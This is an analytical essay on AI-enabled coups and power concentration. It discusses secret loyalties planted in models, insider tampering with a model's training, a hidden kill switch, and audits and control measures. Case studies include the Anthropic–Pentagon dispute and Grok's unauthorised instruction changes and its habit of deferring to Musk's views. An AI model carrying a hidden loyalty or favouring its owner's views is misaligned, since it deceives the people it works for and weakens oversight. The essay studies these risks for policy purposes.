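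They examined each system at ten stages, including its purchase, testing and oversight, and looked for features that promote any of six authoritarian practices. These are a monopoly of force, control of information, safeguards that exist only for show, weaker accountability, punishment of people before they act, and the exclusion of particular groups.

They had expected the features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear divide. Police in Moscow arrested past protesters ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. In the United States, private customers own the data from Flock's cameras, and informal sharing with police lets federal agencies get around state laws. A centralised system can escape oversight because it answers only to the executive, and a scattered one because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Harm also did not depend on sophisticated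 software. The platform in Xinjiang has advanced cameras, but it uses simple rules to determine whom the police detain.

This last finding supports the complaint about delay, since governments can abuse the AI they have without waiting for superhuman AI. It doesn't show that Davidson and colleagues overlooked a coup, because none of the six systems helped anybody overthrow a government. They helped existing authorities watch, punish or kill people, which is a serious danger but not an illegitimate seizure of the state.

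Sania and colleagues name agencies and a company but don't single out a politician to blame. Readers can still act on this. A town council can cancel its contract with Flock Safety without first deciding what it thinks of the president, but it could do little with a warning that referred only to "providers of surveillance technology".

### Does a missing name make people care less?

There is some evidence that people react less strongly when a wrongdoer is unidentified, though none of it concerns AI. For *The Devil You Know* (2005), Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let participants in an economic game punish a player who had acted selfishly. Some participants knew the number of the player they would punish, while for others the player had not yet been chosen. Participants punished more harshly when they had the number, even though they learned nothing about the person from it. Small and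 Loewenstein think people feel more strongly about a definite target of any kind.

If this carries over, a warning about "a company executive" will provoke a milder response than one about a particular executive. But participants knew no more about the numbered player than about the other, so the extra punishment came from having someone to be angry with. An author who adds a name for the same effect makes readers angrier without giving them more reason to be. The selfish player had also already done something, while the chief executive is only someone who could stage a coup. If the author names a politician, the politician's supporters are likely to distrust the author, as Zhang's experiment with *Nature*'s readers suggests, and readers' average sense of urgency might rise or fall.

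The strength of the effect is uncertain too. Small and Loewenstein built on research that found people give more to an identified victim than an unidentified one. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled studies of that effect and found that it was small, and in 2023 Maier and colleagues failed to reproduce one of its best-known demonstrations. There is much less research on punishment.

Anger at a named person may not build support for a safeguard. Someone furious with one executive may want the board to fire him, then lose interest once he is gone. Davidson and colleagues want every company to admit outside auditors, and voters could support that without being angry at anyone.

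Research on false balance in journalism bears on the complaint that equal suspicion misinforms. False balance means giving two views similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although scientists had largely come to agree on the first.

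False balance can mislead even readers who have the correct figures. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts agreed or disagreed with various claims about economics. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts nearly all agreed from those on which they were divided, possibly because the vivid comments made the numbers less clear to them.

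A warning about roles isn't automatically false balance. Reporters on climate change could find out what most scientists thought, but nobody has a comparable count of which leaders would stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues also rank the roles instead of treating them all alike. The comparison to false balance becomes fair once there is good evidence that people in the same role differ, as with the leader who dismissed his auditors.

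### How to name without taking a side

An author with such evidence can publish what someone did and leave out what it might be leading to. Salvaggio's essay includes reports that Musk's team tried to take over a Treasury computer system, and it also claims that technology leaders must know their systems are unsuitable. A Republican could accept the reports and reject the claim. A documented act is also safer to publish. Under English defamation law, a publisher who relies on truth as a defence must prove that a damaging factual claim is true, and it is easier to prove that someone dismissed an auditor than that he has a secret ambition.

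This method is biased towards catching people whose acts leave documents, and a secret loyalty might leave none. Openness can also count against an organisation. SlimmeCheck is the best documented of the six systems because the public can learn how Amsterdam designed and tested it, which is partly why it appears in a study of authoritarian technology. Sania and colleagues also found more detail on the technical workings of the Xinjiang platform than on those of Flock's cameras. Anyone who lists documented acts should therefore also list who refused to provide documents.

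Another way is to publish the criteria first and then name everyone who meets them. Freedom House and V-Dem do this for nearly every country in the world. In the ratings that Sania and colleagues use, V-Dem puts the United Kingdom in a lower category of democracy than the United States. Readers who find this surprising or disagree with it can look up how V-Dem reached its rating. The Future of Life Institute does something similar for AI companies. In summer 2025, its AI Safety Index graded seven of them on 33 indicators, and Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so some companies may distrust its grades, but they can challenge them one indicator at a time.

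Nobody seems to have built such an index for coups, though the conditions that Davidson and colleagues describe would supply much of it. In January, a research group could announce a set of questions for every leading AI company and every government department with a large AI system. Can one person change the system's instructions without a second person's approval? Have outside auditors examined it for hidden loyalties? Does it put any official's orders above the law? In December, the group would publish all the answers, including the good ones and the refusals. It would name a president's department if that department failed the same test the group had applied to his predecessor's. The group would have to fix the questions before it knew the answers, or critics could say it had written them with a culprit in mind.

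This would still require some judgement. For example, a company could require two signatures but let the chief executive appoint both signatories. But arguing about whether that counts as a safeguard is more useful than arguing about whether the chief executive is a good person.

Authors who want to look fair often take examples from several camps instead. This helps readers see that the danger isn't limited to one party, and it tests whether the author holds people he likes to the same standard. It can also mislead. Suppose that ten officials each removed a safeguard from a government AI system in the past year, and that nine of them belong to one party. A report that describes one case from each party will look balanced but suggest that the parties behave alike. Adding that the count was nine to one would help, but Koehler's result suggests that the two stories might still influence readers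 more than the count. It would be better to describe all ten cases, or a few chosen at random, even if those few all come from the same party. If circumstances explain part of the difference, such as one party running most of the departments, the author can say so.

Treating cases symmetrically can mislead readers about how serious they are, as well as how common. Salzburg Global, which holds international meetings, lists Russia, India and China as examples of leader-centred government with technological surveillance. For Russia, it cites a facial recognition system that identified people at banned rallies so that police could detain them. Its charge against India is much vaguer, citing Narendra Modi's "near-messianic image" and the use of biometric tracking. It describes China's social credit system as perhaps the most sophisticated of its kind, although specialists in Chinese law such as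 Jeremy Daum have long argued that popular accounts exaggerate it. Readers who see all three in one paragraph may assume that the evidence for each is equally strong.

The six-system study has a related weakness. It includes both democracies and autocracies by design, so it can show that worrying features exist in both but not how common they are in either. Sania and colleagues also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, and left those that prevent them for later research. That method would find something in almost any country. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that the systems still differ. Control of information and punishment in advance appear in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards for show were more of a problem in those from the United States and Israel. A safeguard for show at least gives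 a journalist or a judge something to hold officials to. In Amsterdam, auditors found the bias, and the city abandoned SlimmeCheck after seeing figures that showed it did worse than the existing method. Listing that project in the same table as Xinjiang gives a quite misleading picture of the two governments, even though the features are described accurately.

Researchers can explain how a danger works and what would count as evidence of it, and leave journalists, inspectors and courts to find out who is responsible. Much of this already happens. Sania and colleagues, for example, relied on *+972 Magazine* for Lavender, on Lighthouse Reports for Amsterdam and on 404 Media for some of the abuses of Flock's cameras. An investigative newspaper expects to make enemies, and has lawyers and editors to help it deal with them. A research institute that leaves the naming to others can keep the trust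 of readers who like the person under investigation.

The arrangement works badly where watchdogs can't see what is happening. Reporters could learn about Lavender from Israeli intelligence officers and about SlimmeCheck from the city itself, but few can learn who is able to change the instructions of an unreleased AI model. Apart from employees, the people most likely to find out are outside researchers the company has invited, and they have reason to write tactfully if they want to be invited back. If they describe what they saw as a risk that "some developers" pose, nobody else can supply the name. To avoid this, a research group could refuse any access agreement that doesn't let it publish which company failed which test. It could also publish the agreement, so that readers know whether a missing name means the group found nothing or had promised to keep quiet.

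## Do safeguards written for roles miss dangers from particular people and firms?

An access agreement of that kind would bind any company that signed it, so nobody would have to decide in advance which company is dangerous. Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose likewise apply to whoever holds a certain job, and an outsider with the right access could check many of them.

| Role | Safeguard | What a breach might look like |
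|---|---|---|
| AI company executives | Auditors look for secret loyalties, with access to the training data, the code and the history of changes to it | The company withholds the training data |
| AI company executives | Security binds even the most senior staff, and several people review all code used to build a model | One person changes the code alone |
| AI developers | The model spec, a document stating how a system should behave, tells it to follow the law and refuse to help plant a loyalty | A tester persuades the system to help |
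| Governments | Contracts restrict what officials may do with a system, and nobody may use it for a party's benefit | An official has the system plan his party's campaign |
| Military commanders | No single person can direct enough AI forces for a coup | One officer's order is enough |
| Military buyers | Several independent companies supply the systems | Every robot runs on one company's model |

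Davidson and colleagues want a team of testers to try to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, under conditions as realistic as possible, to see whether the company notices. They want companies to log how staff use AI systems and to review the logs alongside each person's duties, because a pattern of requests for lobbying advice over many sessions may be suspicious even if a single request is innocent. They also want AI systems to alert several outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. Even when AI can do all the work of building AI, they want different teams of people to control different stages of it.

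All of this is concrete, although nobody is named. Davidson and colleagues think contracts between companies and governments are an especially promising first step, because they are fairly easy to set up and would address much of the risk. They want both parties to have a veto over particularly dangerous projects. In 2026 the US government and one of its AI suppliers fought over a contract roughly like this.

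### A supplier that kept two limits

This dispute tested whether a supplier's terms can restrain a government that dislikes them, though nobody involved was attempting a coup. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI system, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

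In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

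Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

The government held that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government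 and turn down its business, but thinks a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what their systems will do.

Davidson and colleagues had foreseen that governments might want AI without such limits. They had proposed contracts as a check, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. This held in a narrow sense, since Hegseth never rewrote Anthropic's terms. But a government can still end a contract, and it can punish the supplier for refusing a new one.

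Two of the proposed safeguards also worked against each other. Buying from several companies protects an army against a secret loyalty planted by any one of them, but it also makes each company easier to replace, as Hegseth pointed out. Suppose four suppliers all want a contract and would all prefer to forbid mass surveillance. The department can offer the contract to whichever gives way first, so each has a reason to give way before the others. If Congress imposed the same limit on all four, none could win business by dropping it. Davidson and colleagues recommend legislation as well as contracts, and this case suggests that legislation matters more, because without it the executive branch negotiates the limits on its own conduct.

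The word "lawful" was also a problem. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. If so, a system could follow the law, as the first rule on Davidson and colleagues' list requires, and still carry out the surveillance Anthropic feared. Davidson said on AXRP that current law might similarly allow someone to program military robots to obey only the commander in chief. He and his co-authors accept that some dangerous acts are legal and need separate prohibitions, but an "all lawful uses" clause would override any prohibition that exists only in a supplier's terms.

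### Two courts, one record

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description.

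Her reasons depended on details about the people and the company. The department's only justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had it. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, had emailed Amodei the morning after the formal designation to say they were "very close here" to a deal. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining reason.

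On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second statute, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that the person needs no bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, which had not stopped the department from doing business with it for years.

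The judges sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same event. An Anthropic executive had once questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought this disagreement left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as expected, and that Claude might even "fail to engage" in a critical defence system. Lin noted that Amodei had assured the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

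The appeals ruling creates a problem for Davidson and colleagues' recommendation that suppliers also enforce their terms of service technically. Under the majority's reading, a supplier is a risk because it can enforce its limits through training. A company can lose a contract for writing a limit into it, but if the company also builds that limit into its model, it can lose the right to supply other contractors' military work. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now treat any contractor with unwelcome but lawful restrictions as a security threat. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would cover a cloud company that says it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills.

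The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

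A warning that named Hegseth would probably not have helped in April 2025. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anyone checking the relationship for danger would have seen the two sides cooperating. A general description of what a head of government might demand from a supplier came closer to what happened than a list of suspects could have. Names became necessary in 2026, when the courts had to decide who had done what and why.

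### An owner whose posts are easy to find

The second case concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It was not a coup attempt either. In 2025, xAI had to explain Grok's behaviour at least four times.

| 2025 | What Grok did | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Followed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added the instruction without approval |
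| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects | Somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" and got round the review process |
| Early July | Praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | Outdated code had led it to echo users' extremist posts |
| Mid-July | Looked up Musk's views before answering some controversial questions | Having no opinions of its own, it had tried to match its maker's |

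Davidson and colleagues' safeguards fit the first two episodes well because they include review of changes by several people and security against insiders, the protections that failed. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's standing instructions, add further checks on changes and monitor its answers around the clock. An author could have recommended all of these measures without knowing about Musk.

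xAI did not publicly identify who made the change in May. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so many people suspected him, but no public evidence shows that he ordered it. The phrase "unauthorized modification" leaves out who acted, and here that omission hides something useful. The company needs tighter access controls if a junior engineer got round the review, but a stronger board if the person was someone no reviewer would dare overrule. Outsiders may not need a name to tell which case applies, but they do need to know how senior the person was.

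The safeguards are harder to apply to Grok's searches for Musk's opinions. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and saw it search for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. He thought this was probably unintended. An audit for secret loyalties looks for something a person has hidden, but Grok displayed its searches, and apparently nobody had planted the habit. Grok could identify the owner of the company that built it, and inferred from this whose views to consult. An AI system might therefore come to favour a powerful person without anyone planning it.

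This also depended on facts about Musk. He posts his political opinions many times a day on X, a social network he owns and Grok can search. A chatbot with the same habit, made by a company whose owner keeps quiet about politics, would have found little to copy. To detect the problem, a tester would have to ask about subjects on which the real chief executive has spoken and see whether the answers change when the chatbot can't find his posts. She would learn nothing by asking the chatbot whether it defers to "the chief executive".

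The company's remedy was to instruct Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A rule about "your developer and its owners" would have been better than one that named them. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, so the instruction soon needed checking to see whether it still covered everyone it should.

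Security against unauthorised changes also doesn't prevent changes that an owner authorises. On 10 July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation. Musk publicly apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of his. The New York Times later put a set of political questions to several versions of Grok and found that xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. These changes didn't require an insider to bypass a safeguard. A private company is free to give its chatbot political views, but publishing the chatbot's instructions, as Davidson and colleagues recommend and xAI had begun to do, at least lets users see some of the changes.

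The question becomes more serious when a government uses the system. On 14 July 2025, less than a week after the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. In January 2026, Hegseth said Grok would run on the department's networks. A ban on partisan use restrains officials, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal political views that a supplier had built in before delivery. A careful buyer would ask who can change the military version of Grok and whether it ever consults its owner's posts. The buyer should also ask Anthropic, Google and OpenAI these questions, and judge each company on its own answers.

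### Laws with one person in mind

Laws seldom name the people they restrain. In the United States, this is partly because the Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom members of Congress had accused of subversion. A law can be a bill of attainder even if it names no one. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to hold office in a trade union.

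The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing particular people by law, but Congress can sometimes single people out for other reasons. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law in 1974 to take control of his papers and tapes, because he had made an agreement that would have allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually. Nixon argued in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) that this was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial. The Supreme Court considered whether the law imposed a traditional form of punishment, whether it served some other purpose, and whether Congress had meant to punish him. It upheld the law and called Nixon "a legitimate class of one", because the papers of other recent presidents were already safe in libraries and his were in danger. In 1978, Congress passed a general law that made the official records of future presidents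 public property.

A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in December 2024 about a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned in the United States. The law names both companies. It also covers other apps controlled by foreign adversaries, but only after the president has followed a set procedure. The court held that Congress was trying to prevent a future danger, and that a forced sale, for which ByteDance would be paid, was not a punishment. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following month, rejecting a free-speech challenge. Even though the law named its target, it still depended on the president to enforce it, and Trump then put off doing so for about a year.

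Under these cases, Congress could pass a statute about one AI company if it can show a danger specific to that company and doesn't punish it. The ban wouldn't have been much use to Anthropic, because it restrains legislatures and Anthropic's opponents were a president and a cabinet secretary. The company instead relied on free speech, due process and the limits of the procurement laws.

A law that names its target also goes out of date when the official leaves or the company merges. The constitutions of California and Illinois go further than the federal Constitution by forbidding a special law where a general one could apply.

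### Thresholds that fit a few firms

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, shows how a general law can reach a handful of firms. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be closer to California's law and uses the same two thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois SB 315 also selects developers by threshold instead of by name.

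Anyone who follows the industry can work out most of the companies that qualify under California's law, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and probably only a few others. But California hasn't accused any of them of anything, and a new competitor will be covered once it grows large enough.

The thresholds will need attention. Davidson and colleagues think the largest AI company might be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second in 2030, which would take it past the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than 17 minutes. Revenue would then decide almost alone which developers have the heaviest duties, and it would be a poor guide to some of the dangers in their report. The fictional Project Prometheus, a national project with soldiers as its main customers, might have no revenue, and a state couldn't easily regulate a federal project anyway.

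A more serious weakness is that these laws can cover the right firms and still fail to cover this kind of danger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a system that escapes its developer's or user's control. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might do none of these things until he uses it. Companies must explain how they protect unreleased models against unauthorised changes by insiders, but, as with Grok, a chief executive can authorise the change himself. Legislators could close this gap without naming anyone, by requiring independent audits for hidden loyalties.

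### Where a name becomes necessary

Anyone investigating the May 2025 change to Grok would have to find out who made it. Enforcing a rule also requires names, because a court can't issue an order against a role. In the Anthropic case, Lin had to consider what each government agency had done, and ruled for some agencies on certain claims because they had taken no relevant action or only temporary measures. A purchasing officer must likewise decide whether to buy a particular model from a particular company, and a regulator with enough staff to inspect only one company must choose which one.

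General laws, model specs and system designs usually work better without names. If a robot needs approval from two officers before it fires, that requirement should apply whoever the officers are. But tests of these rules should use real names. For example, a spec might prohibit a system from favouring its developer's owners, and testers would check this using the names of the actual owners, the president and his leading opponents.

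A general rule can also make names available when investigators need them. Legislators could require every large developer to record who asked for each change to a model's instructions, who approved it, and who allowed any exception to the usual review. With this record, an inspector could have learned quickly who was responsible for the change to Grok and whether that person outranked the reviewers. Someone outside the company would have to keep a copy, because an executive could alter the original. Courts and legislators from more than one party would need access too, since an official who asked for a change might work for the same government as the inspector.

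## Does a safeguard that names nobody still favour somebody?

Suppose a law lets government inspectors order an AI company to stop training a model. It names nobody, but it gives people who answer to the president control over something that only the chief executive used to control. A law that lets companies refuse military work on their own terms shifts power the other way, from the president to the chief executive. Each law restrains one of the people most likely to stage a coup and may leave another of them stronger.

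Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, raised this problem in an 80,000 Hours interview that Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She worries that some measures against power grabs make one actor less likely to seize power and another more likely, without clearly lowering the overall risk. Government oversight of AI companies may prevent a coup by a company, but it also makes it easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits for secret loyalties could weaken companies as a check on the government. In her example, a well-intentioned company hides a loyalty in its systems so that it can switch them off if a government uses them to seize power, but an auditor who finds every secret loyalty will find that one too.

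I don't think the hidden switch is a good reason to go without audits. Davidson told AXRP that he was nervous about employees secretly tampering with training to prevent a coup, because this is very similar to planting a secret loyalty. He said all such acts should be taboo. An outsider can't tell a switch meant for emergencies from one meant for a coup, and the company's next chief executive would inherit it either way. A company could instead write the switch into its contract, where legislators and judges can see the conditions for using it. The company might lose business as a result, as Anthropic did over its open limits. Hadshar's point about government oversight is harder to answer.

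### When a safeguard raises the total risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspection law halves the risk of a coup by a company but makes a coup by the government a third more likely. Assume also that at most one coup can happen, so the two risks can be added.

| Starting point | Company risk | Government risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risks | 3% falls to 1.5% | 3% rises to 4% | 6% falls to 5.5% |
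| Mostly government | 1% falls to 0.5% | 5% rises to about 6.7% | 6% rises to about 7.2% |

If the company risk is *c* and the government risk is *g*, the law removes *c*/2 and adds *g*/3. It lowers the total risk only if *g* is less than one and a half times *c*. Legislators who vote on it are therefore making an assumption, at least implicitly, about the ratio of *g* to *c*.

They are also guessing at the size of the side effect. If the law raises the government risk by only a tenth, it does good as long as *g* is less than five times *c*, and the second starting point in the table becomes a tie. Someone could also support the law because he thinks a company's coup would be much worse than a government's. If the law raises the government risk by a third, he would have to think a company's coup more than three times as bad to favour the law in the second case. Hadshar sees no robust answer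 to which would be worse. She says some people, asked to choose a world dictator, would prefer the US government because it is more representative and has stronger checks on it, while others would prefer Google because they expect it to be more competent.

Nobody seems to have published separate estimates of the risk from companies and from governments. Davidson's "very made up" 10% is for an AI-enabled coup of any kind in the United States, with no end date. When Filan asked him to explain it, he mostly discussed what a company executive would have to do, and said a couple of the steps might each have a 40% chance. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a head of state could also stage a coup and the two risks should perhaps be added together, but he didn't give a number for either.

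Someone who accepts the 10% total still can't tell from it whether to support the law. If companies account for 4% and the government for 6%, the law changes these to 2% and 8%, and the total stays the same. The law lowers the total if companies account for more than 4% of the original 10%, and raises it if they account for less.

A forecast of AI progress can help with this judgement. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army and take over only after a very large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones and the company pulls far ahead. A head of state who wants military AI to be loyal to him personally doesn't need one company to be far ahead, because he could buy the systems from several evenly matched companies. Someone who expects fairly gradual progress should therefore attribute more of the risk to governments and be more careful about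 giving them new powers. That conclusion doesn't require any opinion about the current president.

Hadshar also worries about outcomes that an estimate of coups would leave out. In one of her examples, Americans still vote, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. An inspection law that prevented every coup might do nothing to prevent this.

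### Who would oversee whom?

Much depends on who oversees AI, as events in the United States show. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for more oversight of AI, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the country already has such a president and that the federal government has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. Scribner (2026) notes in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for regulation.

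Trump's claim is about an office, so it would also apply to his successor. But a president can be a guardrail only against other people. Elections, Congress and the courts restrain the president today, as someone who agrees with Trump might point out, but AI systems loyal to the president could weaken those restraints by replacing officials and soldiers.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee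 this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government won't appoint a common auditor and that the signatories didn't agree on a single testing method. The promises are voluntary, although the accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it "may make sense to codify" them later.

The accord gives some protection against accidents, but little against a coup. The companies agreed to watch for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure their technology "behaves as intended", but they did not say whose intentions count. If a chief executive has a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, the model behaves as he intended, and an auditor who checks only that the company's controls work might approve it. The president also signed, but only the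 companies made promises, and none of the four restricts what he may do with their systems.

Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

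All of them serve in the administration, and none is a legislator or judge. Michael also wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. No one could learn from his job title alone that a member of the new body has been in a bitter dispute with one of the companies it deals with.

| Overseer | Whom they oversee | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| A company's internal team | The company's own engineers | The company's managers |
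| The outside auditor | The company's controls | The company |
| The board committee | The company's managers | Shareholders, which at Meta means Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes |
| The Super Intelligence Force | AI companies | The president |
| Committees of Congress | AI companies and the administration | Congress, and ultimately voters |

Only the last row has anyone overseeing the president.

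The Force may not be very powerful. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that, under its charter, the Force is to review the risks of AI and how companies report incidents, and to recommend improvements under powers the government already has. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027. But Clayton sounded more ambitious in October. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. As an example, he cited Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repetition.

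In that case a company's system had intruded on the government, so it made sense for the company to answer to the government. But suppose a company's logs show a White House official asking its system to plan how to keep the president in office after he loses an election. If the company had to send every incident report to the Force, it would be reporting this to a body that answers to the president, and it might prefer to stay silent. The rule would restrain both sides much better if the company also had to send each report to senior members of both parties in Congress at the same time.

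The Justice Department has since set up its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates civil and criminal cases that involve AI, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation and again before they bring charges. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. The ordinary purpose of coordination is to keep two offices from pursuing the same company in conflicting ways, but it could also let people close to the president learn of an investigation into a company he likes, or encourage one into a company he dislikes. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it in either way.

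Nvidia, one of the accord's signatories, came under a different kind of pressure in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November while the board was investigating whether a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November, the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had brought him back, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors. Nvidia had also lost roughly a trillion dollars in market value after the resignation, so the directors may have had their own reasons. But the accord relies on boards to oversee their companies, and a board that gives way to a president can't be much of a check on him.

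### A check that changed parties

Congress became a stronger check on the administration when Democrats won majorities in both houses on 3 November. Lau and colleagues describe plans for hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and how close the White House is to the industry. These are only promises until the new Congress meets in January 2027, and rivalry between committees may slow them down. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

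The election also changed whom a neutral rule would favour. If Congress had passed a law in October requiring companies to brief the chairs of certain committees, the information would have gone to Republicans. From January, it would go to Democrats under the same law, and they could use it against a Republican president or to embarrass companies that had supported him. Also briefing the most senior member of the other party on each committee would remove most of the advantage.

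Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people may come to see measures against power concentration as left-wing or right-wing and oppose them for that reason. Her article for the organisation was originally about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject to "extreme power concentration", partly because coups seemed a "spicy" topic that people would fight over and partly because she had come to care more about other dangers. Milder language may help at first, but supporters of a president will still notice if only his opponents receive the briefings.

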